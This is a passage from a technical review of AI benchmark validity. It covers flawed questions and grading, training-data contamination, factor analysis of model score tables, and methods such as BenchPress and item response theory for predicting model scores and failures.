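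Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, audited nine datasets using question-level results from HELM's leaderboards. They reasoned that if an average score measures a single ability, models that succeed on one question should tend to succeed on the others. They flagged the 50 questions in each dataset that fit this pattern worst and sent them to experts for review. In the dataset where the method worked best, the experts found flaws in 84% of the flagged questions. Because they reviewed only flagged questions, this figure does not show how common flaws are in the dataset as a whole.

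They also used a language model to help review the first 100 GSM8K questions, and found about 30 invalid, nearly all because of grading faults in HELM. In one problem about the total price of popsicles and ice cream bars, the grader accepted "$7" but marked "$7.00" wrong. A low score on such questions could make a model look weak at arithmetic when it had only written out the cents.

Faulty questions can also produce undeserved successes. One question in AIR-Bench, a safety test, checks whether a model will write a harmful stereotype by asking, in heavy slang, for a character who is a scheming South Asian "bird" (a woman). Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) raises a similar concern about HellaSwag, a HELM dataset in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. If a model can pick the right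 ending without reading the passage, its success isn't evidence of common sense.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their method can flag a sound question that requires an unusual ability, because it can break the overall pattern in the same way as a flawed question. Their experts can tell the two apart, but a benchmark builder who automatically deleted every flagged question would lose some of the best evidence of models' particular weaknesses.

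Careful checking does not always prevent these faults. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems from open-source Python projects, in which a model must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI helped create it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

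In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests were too narrow. One of these tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for behavior that wasn't in the description. For example, one problem describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three.

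OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. But it amounts to 82 problems, which means at least 16% of the 500 are flawed. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 96 problems unsolved, and flaws in the test may have caused many of those failures.

The builder argues in its defence that such tests are very hard to write. A perfect test would accept every correct solution and reject every shortcut, and OpenAI needed several rounds of expert review to find the faults in this set. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark, once described the benchmark's error rate as "relatively low", but the group's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

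OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. By July 2026 OpenAI had audited that test too, judged almost 30% of it broken and withdrawn the recommendation, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The Decoder, a technology news site, attributes the flaws to the use of tasks from real software projects, which can be too strict, too vague or misleading for a model that has only the task description.

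### Contamination

During its audit, OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. A model without that memory would probably have failed the problem, and neither result would have shown how well either model programs.

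Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways this happens. Developers collect web pages that include the benchmark's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. They may also train on sets of questions and answers that resemble the benchmark, or add test questions on purpose to raise a score. Searching the training data for exact matches misses paraphrased questions.

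Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, use a method that doesn't require access to the training data. It works on base models, which developers have so far trained mainly to continue text. The researchers give the model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answers. They count how many other questions from the same test it reproduces word for word, including the answer options and the correct answer. After answering one question from OpenBookQA, a science quiz, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 14 of the next 15 correctly.

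Results varied widely across the four models and 20 benchmarks. ERNIE reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA and 80.1% of GSM8K, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced none of OpenBookQA and 0.8% of GSM8K. The four models reproduced between 0.7% and 3.9% of BIG-bench Hard. A low figure doesn't prove that the training data exclude the benchmark, because a model may have been trained on a question without reproducing it.

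Qin and colleagues also recompute each model's score with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average drops from 85.17 to 68.55, which moves it from first to last of the four models. This correction is deliberately harsh, and the result isn't a measure of the model's true ability. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE drops from 98.6% to 14.2%, but only 14.6% of the questions could still earn marks, so it must have answered about 97% of those correctly. Either ERNIE can answer such questions without having memorised them, or the method failed to detect many that it had memorised.

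*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measures how much contamination raises a score by controlling which answers models see in training. Singh wrote 2,048 four-option programming tasks whose right answers couldn't be worked out from the tasks themselves, then trained pairs of models, with each model in a pair seeing the answers to a different half. Models scored about 25% on tasks whose answers they hadn't seen, as expected from guessing, and 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher on tasks whose answers they had seen. Some of the gain remained when Singh reworded or restructured the tasks. But the models still got most of these tasks wrong, even though each answer had appeared 64 times in training. So a question's presence in the training data doesn't show that a model's success on it came from memory.

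### Effects on rankings and forecasts

These reviews and audits find threats to validity, but most do not measure how much those threats reduce the scores' predictive value. The damage may be small if a defect affects all models alike. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU. A model that has memorised the original wording should do worse on the paraphrase. They checked this on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, and found that training on the test questions produced an average gap of 18.7 points between scores on the two versions.

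Among the public models, the two rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. This is good evidence that contamination had little effect on comparisons among those models. But the models are fairly old, from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and Singh's results suggest that paraphrasing removes only part of the benefit of having seen a question. Xiao and Cheng partly address this with a second comparison on newly written questions, which still gave a correlation of 0.972. They also accept that rankings can change when one model is much more contaminated than the others, as ERNIE seems to be.

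Model rankings can be stable even when many recorded failures are false. Suppose 10% of a task's answer keys are wrong, and every model is marked wrong on those questions. A model that can solve 90% of the problems scores 81%, and one that can solve 70% scores 63%. The ranking is correct, and a forecaster could predict either model's score on more questions from the same flawed source. But wrong keys account for 10 of the stronger model's 19 points of recorded failure, compared with 10 of the weaker model's 37, so the stronger model's recorded failures reveal less about it.

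Benchmark builders rarely check whether scores predict performance elsewhere. Bean and colleagues' records show only 23 benchmarks whose builders compared the results with those from a more realistic setting, such as comparing a model's medical exam scores with its performance in helping doctors. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% of the papers made a comparison with a more realistic setting, but most of these are cases in which the reviewers considered the benchmark realistic already.

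## How well scores on some benchmarks predict scores on others

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, even when their subjects have little in common. Researchers can therefore often estimate a model's score on a test it has not taken. This is the best evidence against the critics' claim that benchmark scores have little predictive value. How much it helps in predicting failures depends on why the scores are correlated.

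### Factors in a score table

Suppose four models take four tests, with these results:

| Model | Algebra | Geometry | History | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Q | 60% | 55% | 70% | 55% |
| R | 40% | 25% | 50% | 45% |
| S | 30% | 10% | 40% | 40% |

One number per model is enough to reproduce all 16 scores. Give P a general strength of 2, Q 1, R −1 and S −2. Each score is then

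$$s_{mb} = \mu_b + \lambda_b\, g_m$$

Here $\mu_b$ is the average score on test $b$, $g_m$ is the strength of model $m$, and $\lambda_b$ is the test's loading, the number of points a model gains per unit of strength. The loadings are 10 for algebra, 15 for geometry, 10 for history and 5 for law. If a fifth model scores 65% on algebra, its strength must be 1.5, and the formula predicts 62.5% on geometry, 75% on history and 57.5% on law.

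A score table is low-rank if a few numbers for each model and each test are enough to reproduce it. Real tables are only approximately low-rank. Researchers use factor analysis to look for hidden quantities, called factors, that account for the correlations between tests. One factor might reflect a model's general strength, and a second might reflect whether the model is better or worse at mathematics than that strength suggests. Researchers usually report the share of the variance in scores that the factors account for. If a test's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with a factor, the factor accounts for 64% (0.8²) of their variance.

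### One general factor or several

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to HELM's results for 29 models on 27 tasks. They make the critics' case against BIG-bench and HELM in their introduction, and they hoped to improve on such suites by identifying the abilities that underlie the scores.

The average correlation between two HELM tasks was 0.56, and three factors accounted for 82% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues interpret the factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). A single scale would have hidden that models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling.

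These results are suggestive at best, because 29 models is a very small sample. The three-factor model fits the data poorly by the usual standards of social science, as Kearns points out and Burnell and colleagues expected. A second method, better suited to small samples, produced similar groups of tasks, but the factor labels don't fit every task. A test of social bias and a test of common misconceptions had the highest loadings on the reasoning factor, while two tasks that require deductive reasoning had low ones. Two versions of OpenAI's text-davinci scored 3.6 and 3.1 on this factor, and the next best model scored 1.0. Much of the "reasoning" factor may therefore reflect whatever set those two closely related models apart.

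In a larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-copies and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests. All the correlations between tests were positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human test-takers. A single general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Ilić and Gignac had also expected four narrower abilities, but found only one, a mixture of knowledge and reading.

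Ilić and Gignac suggest reasons why the factor is stronger in models than in people. Models don't get tired or distracted, so their scores are more consistent, and all 12 tests were in text. They also dropped some questions because models that got them right did not tend to do better on the rest of the test. Dropping these questions probably strengthened the correlations.

The general factor accounts for an average of 65.6% of the variance in test scores, but this share differs widely between tests. It is about 92% for one set of mathematics questions and only 41% for the test most weakly related to the factor. Scores on the same subject are also not reliably strongly correlated. The lowest correlation in the table, 0.35, is between two sets of questions from MMLU's elementary mathematics test. These sets were short (51 and 41 questions), which makes scores noisier, but correcting for this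 would raise the correlation only to about 0.44. The scores for ethics and law, by contrast, had a correlation of 0.99 with those for miscellaneous knowledge.

The number of factors also depends on which benchmarks are in the table. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) counted the components (which are similar to factors) needed to account for 90% of the variance. The 57 subjects of MMLU required two, while a table of 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards required eight.

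Scores on one dataset seem to predict scores on another much less often in BIG-bench than in HELM. Subramani, Gomez and Diab (2025), in *SimBA*, tried to make such predictions using a straight line and two kinds of curve. They counted a pair of datasets as unrelated if the best fit explained less than half of the variance. In BIG-bench Lite, 61.6% of pairs were unrelated, compared with 37.5% in HELM and 7.7% in MMLU. They needed 21 of BIG-bench Lite's 74 datasets to nearly reproduce its ranking of models. Picking datasets at random would have taken about 25.

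In HELM, scores on a single dataset nearly reproduced the overall ranking of models, even though scores were unrelated for more than a third of the dataset pairs. A well-chosen test can therefore indicate a model's overall rank but still poorly predict its score on another test.

*Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, an online review, notes that the results of factor analysis hold only for the models tested.

 

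Suppose differences in general strength between models contribute a standard deviation of 15 points to scores on some test, and everything else contributes 5 points. General strength then accounts for 90% of the variance (225/250). Among the leading models, it might contribute only 5 points, and its share would fall to 50% (25/50) even though the test and the models are the same.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

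The Epoch Capabilities Index is an everyday use of the general factor. Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score per model, so people can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks, or released so far apart in time that no single benchmark is informative about both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, likens the approach to item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams.

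Each model has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, which describes how quickly scores rise with capability. The expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together, using models tested on more than one benchmark to link the benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, the formula gives expected scores of 27% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73% for GPT-5.

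Epoch AI's index is good for following progress over time. For example, Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. But the index is little help in predicting particular failures. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 both score 147.1, so the index can't be used to tell which is more likely to fail at a given task. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

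### Predicting BIG-bench scores

Ye and colleagues trained a network to predict BIG-bench scores, using records from 51 models in six families. Its R² was above 95% in a random test and 86% in a harder test that held back certain families on certain tasks. The typical error (root mean square) in the harder test was 8.4 points.

Much of this success comes from knowing which tasks are hard. In the random test, a simple formula that added an effect for each model to an effect for each task reached an R² of 71%. Ye and colleagues also measured the correlation between the network's forecasts and the actual scores within each task, which averaged 0.82 in the random test but only 0.62 in the harder one. So forecasts of which models will do badly on a particular task are likely to be much less accurate than an R² of 86% suggests.

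Ye and colleagues call both tests interpolation, because only the combinations of model, task and number of worked examples were new. Extrapolating to future models, as BIG-bench's designers hoped to do, is harder. When Ye and colleagues left all results for the largest version of Google's PaLM out of the training data, R² fell to 15% and the typical error rose to 27 points. Adding back a tenth of those results raised R² to 68%.

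They also looked for a small set of tasks from which to predict the rest of BIG-bench. BIG-bench Hard, with 24 tasks in their data, predicted the rest no better than 16 tasks picked at random. Forecasts based on it even ranked a Google model above a GPT-3 model that did better on the full suite. Its creators chose the tasks for their difficulty, so this is not really a fault in BIG-bench Hard, but developers who use it as a smaller substitute for the full suite may be misled.

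### Sudden improvement with scale

On some BIG-bench tasks, small models fail almost completely and larger ones suddenly succeed. Researchers call abilities that appear this way emergent. They are hard to forecast because the scores of small models show no sign of the improvement.

A score can jump even if the underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose a task requires ten correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will solve 3% of the problems. At 80% per step it will solve 11%, at 90% it will solve 35%, and at 99% it will solve 90%. Someone who measured accuracy per step could see an improvement coming that they might miss if they looked only at the scores.

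In the random test, Ye and colleagues' network predicted scores on emergent tasks almost as well as on other tasks, with an R² of 94% compared with 95%. One of the most predictable tasks was a kind of modified arithmetic that BIG-bench's designers had singled out because scores on it improved suddenly. Ye and colleagues think the network had learned about the jump from similar records, such as those of the same model with a different number of worked examples. Such records help fill gaps in a table of scores after some model has made the jump, but they don't help predict the first jump. The network also sometimes predicted jumps that didn't happen.

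### BenchPress

The best recent evidence that scores on some benchmarks predict scores on others comes from *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026). They collected published scores from announcements, technical reports and leaderboards, merged near-duplicates, and kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8. The resulting table covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, but only 2,604 of its 11,172 cells (23.3%) contain a score. Their program, BenchPress, predicts the missing scores.

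To find out how many factors the table needs, they first hid some scores and tried to recover them. Two factors gave the smallest error. The first is general capability, and all 133 benchmarks load on it in the same direction. The second separates models that do relatively well on coding and long documents from those that do relatively well on competition mathematics and searching the web. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI had earlier found a similar pattern in the data behind the Capabilities Index, with a general factor and a second one related to the model's developer.

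Zeng and Papailiopoulos also extracted smaller tables with no missing scores, and two factors accounted for more than 90% of the variance in each. This second check is weaker evidence than it seems, because the complete tables are tiny. One has 42 models but only 4 benchmarks, and another has 13 benchmarks but only 6 models. The first check doesn't prove that only two factors exist either, since further factors may be real but too hard to estimate from so few scores. Smola, who used an earlier version of the data, found that too few models had scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations between those benchmarks well.

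BenchPress makes its predictions in four steps:

1. It converts each percentage score $s$ to $\log(s/(100-s))$. This stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 90% to 99% counts for about as much as going from 50% to 90%.
2. It puts all benchmarks on a common scale, with the same average and spread.
3. It estimates an average for each model and each benchmark, and two further numbers for each to capture how they interact.
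4. It adds these parts together for every empty cell and converts the result back to an ordinary score.

In symbols, the prediction in step 4, before conversion, is

$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x} + (\bar{x}_m - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x}_b - \bar{x}) + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the overall average, $\bar{x}_m$ and $\bar{x}_b$ are the averages for the model and the benchmark, and the $u$ and $v$ terms are the further numbers from step 3.

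Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested the program in several ways:

| Test | Result | Do revealed scores count as zero error? |
|---|---|---|
| Hide half of each model's known scores | Median error of 4.6 points | No |
| Reveal each model's scores on five chosen benchmarks | Median error of 3.93 points | Yes |
| Predict a new release from older models and five of its own scores | Median error of 4.83 points | Yes |
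| Say which of two models did better on a benchmark | Right for 83.8% of untied pairs, and for 92.1% of pairs at least five points apart | Not applicable |

The first result is the fairest measure of accuracy. It means that half of the predictions were within 4.6 points of the true score. An error of this size matters little for a model that scores 50% but a great deal for one that scores 95%, because a forecast 4.6 points off would put the second model's failure rate at 0.4% or 9.6% instead of 5%.

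The median errors reported for BenchPress are lower than they should be because they count each revealed score as an error of zero. If a new release has 25 known scores and BenchPress is given five of them, the median is taken over five zeros and 20 real errors, which makes it the eighth smallest real error. If BenchPress is given ten, the median is the third smallest of 15 real errors. Counting the zeros must therefore explain some of the improvement that Zeng and Papailiopoulos report for new releases, where the median error fell from 9.20 points with one revealed score to 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

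They also used the same table to choose the five benchmarks in the second test and to measure the error, and they warn that another table might require a different set. The test on new releases is stricter in this respect, because BenchPress used data only from models released before the one it was predicting. That test covered 27 models, each with more than 20 published scores, so it is weaker evidence about models that few people have tested.

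These predictions are still useful. A developer could save a lot of money by running five existing benchmarks and using the scores to roughly estimate how a new model would do on dozens of others. When two models differ clearly on a benchmark, BenchPress usually ranks them correctly.

BenchPress is far less dependable for unusual models. Its error for the hardest model to predict was about 40 times that for the easiest. Predictions were worse for weaker models, for models with few known scores and for models without a close peer in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that BenchPress can't reliably predict the scores of a model whose pattern of strengths and weaknesses resembles no other's, and such models are the ones whose failures would be most surprising.

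One study partly addresses unreliable predictions by estimating how far to trust each one. If several prediction methods disagree about a score, the prediction is more likely to be wrong. Among the 20% of predictions rated most trustworthy, the median error was only 1.83 points. A developer could accept those predictions and run the benchmarks for the rest.

All of these methods predict how new models will score on benchmarks that other models have already been tested on. BenchPress can't place a benchmark on its two factors until some models have scores on it, so it can't make predictions for a new task. Burnell and colleagues argue that factors could help with new tasks too, if someone knows which abilities the new task requires. Factor analysis of old scores does not show which abilities a new task requires.

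### What a general factor explains about one failure

Suppose model Q, from the table of four tests, gets a question about circles wrong. Based on the general factor, Q's expected score on geometry is 55%, so a wrong answer is unsurprising. But that estimate is the same for every geometry question, so it can't explain why Q got this one wrong and the next one right.

A general factor can appear in benchmark scores even if there is no general ability, so low general ability may not be why a model failed. For example, suppose reading, arithmetic and following instructions are unrelated skills. One test requires reading and arithmetic, another requires arithmetic and following instructions, and a third requires reading and following instructions. If each score is the sum of two equally variable skills, every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, because every pair shares one skill. A single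 factor fits these correlations perfectly. A model might fail the first test only because it is bad at arithmetic, but nobody could tell this from its low position on the general factor.

Scores can also be correlated because many public models are modified versions of the same base model and inherit its strengths and weaknesses. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* tries to correct for this in data on more than 1,500 models. It then finds a causal chain from general problem-solving through instruction-following to mathematical reasoning. This is more informative than a list of factors because someone could test it by improving a model's instruction-following and checking whether its mathematics improves. But the finding rests on only six benchmarks and concerns differences between models' scores, not why a model got a particular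 answer wrong.

BenchPress can predict a model's benchmark score without explaining it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed all other benchmarks in the same category as the one they wanted to predict, such as all the other mathematics tests, and found no significant change in the error. So BenchPress may correctly predict a low mathematics score without using the model's results on any other mathematics test.

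Factors are more helpful for finding failures that a model's general weakness doesn't explain. If Q had scored 30% on geometry, 25 points below the forecast, the cause might be something about geometry, a fault in the test or an answer format that Q handles badly. Someone would have to run the geometry test to notice the gap, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos accept that running a benchmark can reveal failures that a predicted score would not show.

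## Tests of prediction for single questions, stronger models and unseen tasks

Suppose a model answers 720 of 900 questions correctly, and a forecaster who knows only this average gives every question a 0.8 chance of success. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. Someone with time to check 300 answers would therefore have to pick them at random and would find about 60 of the 180 mistakes.

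Another forecaster, who has noticed that the model struggles with one kind of question, gives it a 0.5 chance of answering each of the 300 questions of that kind correctly and a 0.95 chance on each of the other 600. If the model gets 150 of the 300 and 570 of the 600 right, this forecast is perfectly calibrated too. But its AUROC is 0.81, and checking the answers to the first 300 would find 150 mistakes. The two forecasts predict the model's average score equally well, which is what most studies of benchmark prediction measure.

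### Assessors and item response theory

An assessor is a separate system that predicts whether a given model will answer a given question correctly. It can use the question's text, other models' answers to the same question, or ratings of the abilities the question demands. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for assessors, requires each assessor to predict without seeing the model's answer. A user can then withhold a risky question from the model or send it to a person, and a persuasive wrong answer can't affect the prediction.

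One of their measures is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). In the example, it is 0.16 for the constant forecast and 0.115 for the forecast that separates the two kinds of question. Brier scores aren't comparable between models with different averages, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also use a rescaled version, Winkler's score. A perfect assessor gets 1, a constant forecast of the model's average gets 0, and the better forecast in the example gets about 0.42.

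Item response theory, the method from educational testing behind Epoch AI's index, can turn other models' answers into an assessor. Epoch AI fits a curve to each benchmark, whereas item response theory fits one to each question. In the two-parameter version, as Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, present it, model $m$ answers question $x$ correctly with probability

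$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_x(\theta_m-\delta_x)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $\delta_x$ is the question's difficulty, and $\alpha_x$ is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2, because 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. If the difficulty is 2 and the discrimination is the same, its chance is 12%.

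A program estimates all these numbers from a record of which models answered which questions correctly. It can then estimate a new model's ability from a few answers and forecast its results on the other questions in the record. But it can't estimate the difficulty of a question that no model has answered, so this version can't forecast results on a new task.

The formula also assumes that each model has only one ability. If all questions have the same discrimination, their order of difficulty should be the same for every model, so the formula cannot represent both a model that is good at law and bad at arithmetic and a model with the opposite strengths. Multidimensional versions give each model several abilities, which different questions require in different proportions.

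### New models on tasks that other models have taken

Krumdick and colleagues tested a multidimensional version in April 2026. They first built the Wide-scale Item Level Dataset (WILD), which contains the answers of 65 models to each of 109,564 questions. The questions come from 163 tasks in 27 datasets, including BIG-bench Hard and BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

They then split the models at random into 55 for training and 10 for testing, and repeated this 20 times. For each test model, the assessor picked questions one at a time from 16 tasks and updated its estimate of the model's abilities after each answer. It used these estimates to forecast the model's average score on 112 other tasks. The forecasts were off by less than 7 points on average after 16 questions, and by less than 6 after 128.

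Picking questions one at a time helps because an answer reveals little if the model was almost certain to get the question right. If ability is treated as a single quantity, then among questions that separate stronger from weaker models equally well, the most informative is one the model has a 50% chance of getting right. Krumdick and colleagues also considered how many tokens (word-sized pieces of text) each question uses, since one BIG-Bench Extra Hard question about faulty tables can use as many tokens as 60 MMLU questions about world religions. Favouring informative questions that use few tokens reduced the number a model had to read and write to reach an error of 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000.

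The forecasts were better than an error of just under 7 points suggests, because each actual score rests on 128 questions. Even someone who knew a model's true success rate on every task would miss by about 3 points on average. Forecasting other tasks was also only a little harder than forecasting the same one, since the error was still about 5.5 points when all 16 questions came from a single task and the forecast covered that task's remaining questions.

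But the 112 tasks were new only to the ten test models. The 55 training models had already answered every question in them, so the assessor began with estimates of each question's difficulty, which it also used to choose which 16 questions to ask. This is good evidence about new models, but it doesn't show that anyone could forecast results on a task that no model has taken.

The errors are also in predicting task averages, not results on single questions. Krumdick and colleagues accept that errors on single questions might better show how well an assessor predicts a model, but they report errors on task averages because these are easier to interpret and closer to how most people use benchmarks. By this measure, an assessor that gave every question in a task the same probability could have no error.

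BIG-bench Hard, MATH (competition mathematics) and SQuAD (reading comprehension) were among the datasets with the largest errors. The hardest model to predict was Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, which fits BenchPress's trouble with unusual models.

Krumdick and colleagues left reasoning models out of the main analysis, although today's leading models are of this kind. They checked one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, using eight tasks to estimate its abilities and eight others to test the forecasts. Letting it reason at length did not noticeably increase the forecast errors. WILD also includes few long tasks, such as planning or using tools over many steps, which may require abilities that its questions don't measure.

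### Models stronger than those in the records

Krumdick and colleagues chose their test models at random, so for most of them the training set included models of similar strength. A developer with a new flagship model, however, may have records only for weaker models.

*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) distinguishes two main kinds of benchmark prediction. One predicts missing scores in a table, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos do with BenchPress, and the other estimates a model's full score on a benchmark from its answers to a few questions.

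Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways of estimating a model's full benchmark score from its answers to 50 questions. They used 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. The simplest method is to ask the new model 50 random questions and report the share it gets right. Most of the others use earlier models' results to learn how answers to the selected questions relate to the full score.

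These records helped when the earlier and new models were drawn at random from the same pool. The simple average was off by 4.8 points and the best learned method by 2.7. That method tried 10,000 random sets of questions, fitted a regression to each, and kept the set that worked best on earlier models it had held back. A regression on a single random set was off by 2.9 points, so the search added little.

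Zhang and colleagues then trained the prediction methods on the weakest half of the models and tested them on the strongest 30%. The simple average did about as well as before, with an error of 4.6 points. The best learned method's error rose to 12.8 points, and it did worse than the simple average on all 19 benchmarks. Increasing the number of questions to 200 only lowered its error to 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the simple average.

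A likely reason is that this kind of regression pulls its forecasts towards the scores of the models it learned from, and none of those models scored as high as the new ones. Strong models may also fail on different questions. Zhang and colleagues measured similarity by how often two models succeed and fail on the same questions, compared with chance. Two models that each score 80% would agree on 68% of questions by chance, because both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. If they agree on 84%, halfway between chance and complete agreement, their similarity is 0.5. Almost every method except the simple average tended to make larger errors on models that were less similar to the earlier ones.

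One method that uses the records did hold up. Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) starts with the new model's average on a random sample and corrects for a sample that happens to be easy or hard. To do this, it fits a regression that predicts the new model's result on each question from the earlier models' results on the same question. With $n$ sampled questions out of $N$, the estimate is

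$$\hat{s} = \bar{s}_{\text{sample}} + \frac{N-n}{N}\left(\bar{g}_{\text{rest}}-\bar{g}_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{s}_{\text{sample}}$ is the new model's actual average on the sample, and $\bar{g}_{\text{sample}}$ and $\bar{g}_{\text{rest}}$ are the regression's average forecasts for the sampled questions and for the rest.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 50 sampled questions right on a benchmark of 1,000. The regression forecasts an average of 78% on the sample and 72% on the other 950 questions, so the sample was probably easier than the rest. The estimate is 80 + 0.95 × (72 − 78) = 74.3%. If the regression's forecasts were 20 points too low on every question, both averages would drop by 20 points and the estimate would stay the same. If its forecasts didn't separate easy questions from hard ones, the two averages would be about equal and the estimate would stay near 80%.

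With 50 questions, AIPW had an average error of 4.0 points for the stronger models and beat the simple average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. The gain is modest, since the simple average over 100 random questions had an error of only 3.1 points. With 200 questions, both methods were off by 2.0 points.

Zhang and colleagues go further and say that doubling the number of questions makes the simple average better than every other method, even among similar models. Their overall averages don't support this. Among similar models, the simple average had an error of 3.3 points with 100 questions, compared with 2.7 points for the best learned method with 50.

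In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (May 2026), Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao ran a similar test with a more accurate method of their own. It selects questions that help predict the full score without duplicating one another, and its regression also accounts for pairs of answers. On seven datasets, they fitted the method to the answers of 30 models, then asked each new model a tenth of the questions.

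For new models similar to the earlier ones, the method's average error was only 1.5 points. Fitting it to the weakest half of the models and forecasting the top 30% raised the error to 10.5 points. Fitting it to the bottom 70% instead, which left no gap in strength between the groups, still gave an error of 7.6 points. AIPW's error rose only from 2.4 to 2.9 points, and the simple average's from 2.8 to 3.1. The difference between AIPW and the simple average is small enough to be due to chance.

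The rankings also got worse. The share of model pairs that Bowyer and colleagues' method put in the wrong order rose from 8% to 24%, while the simple average got about 12% wrong in both tests. But leaving out a whole family of models, such as Qwen, barely changed their method's error, so stronger models caused it much more trouble than models from an unfamiliar developer.

Both studies also tried a method that combines item response theory with a weighted average of the model's actual answers. Its error rose much less than the regressions' did, from 3.3 to 4.7 points in Zhang and colleagues' test and from 1.9 to 3.7 in Bowyer and colleagues'. Krumdick and colleagues' assessor may therefore lose less accuracy on stronger models than the regressions did, but there is little direct evidence beyond the small check on Sonnet 4.6.

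The tests probably make prediction harder than it normally is, because developers usually have records of the previous generation's best models. But a developer can't know in advance how unusual a new model's failures will be. A random sample avoids this problem but requires asking more questions.

### New questions from a familiar task

These error figures don't show whether a method can predict which questions a model will get wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues tested this using 41 models' results on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For each model, they trained assessors on some of the questions and tested them on others. Each assessor used one of four ways to convert a question's text into numbers and one of three standard classifiers, which made 492 pairs of model and assessor.

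Most of the assessors were only slightly better or worse than guessing. A few had an AUROC of about 0.7 or a Winkler's score of about 0.15, well short of the 0.81 and 0.42 in the opening example. All the assessors that ranked questions well were for fairly accurate models. For the weakest models, no assessor had a better Winkler's score than a constant forecast of the model's average.

To see whether such forecasts could be useful in practice, Pacchiardi and colleagues had each assessor reject the questions the model seemed most likely to get wrong. They then measured how many questions remained when the model's error rate on them was acceptably low. In the opening example, a user who tolerates 5% errors could keep 600 of the 900 questions with the better forecast and none with the constant one. On MMLU-Pro, the best pairs did fairly well at a 20% tolerance, partly because the best model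 was already right 75% of the time. The share of questions they could keep fell sharply at 10%, and at tolerances below 5% it was close to zero for every assessor.

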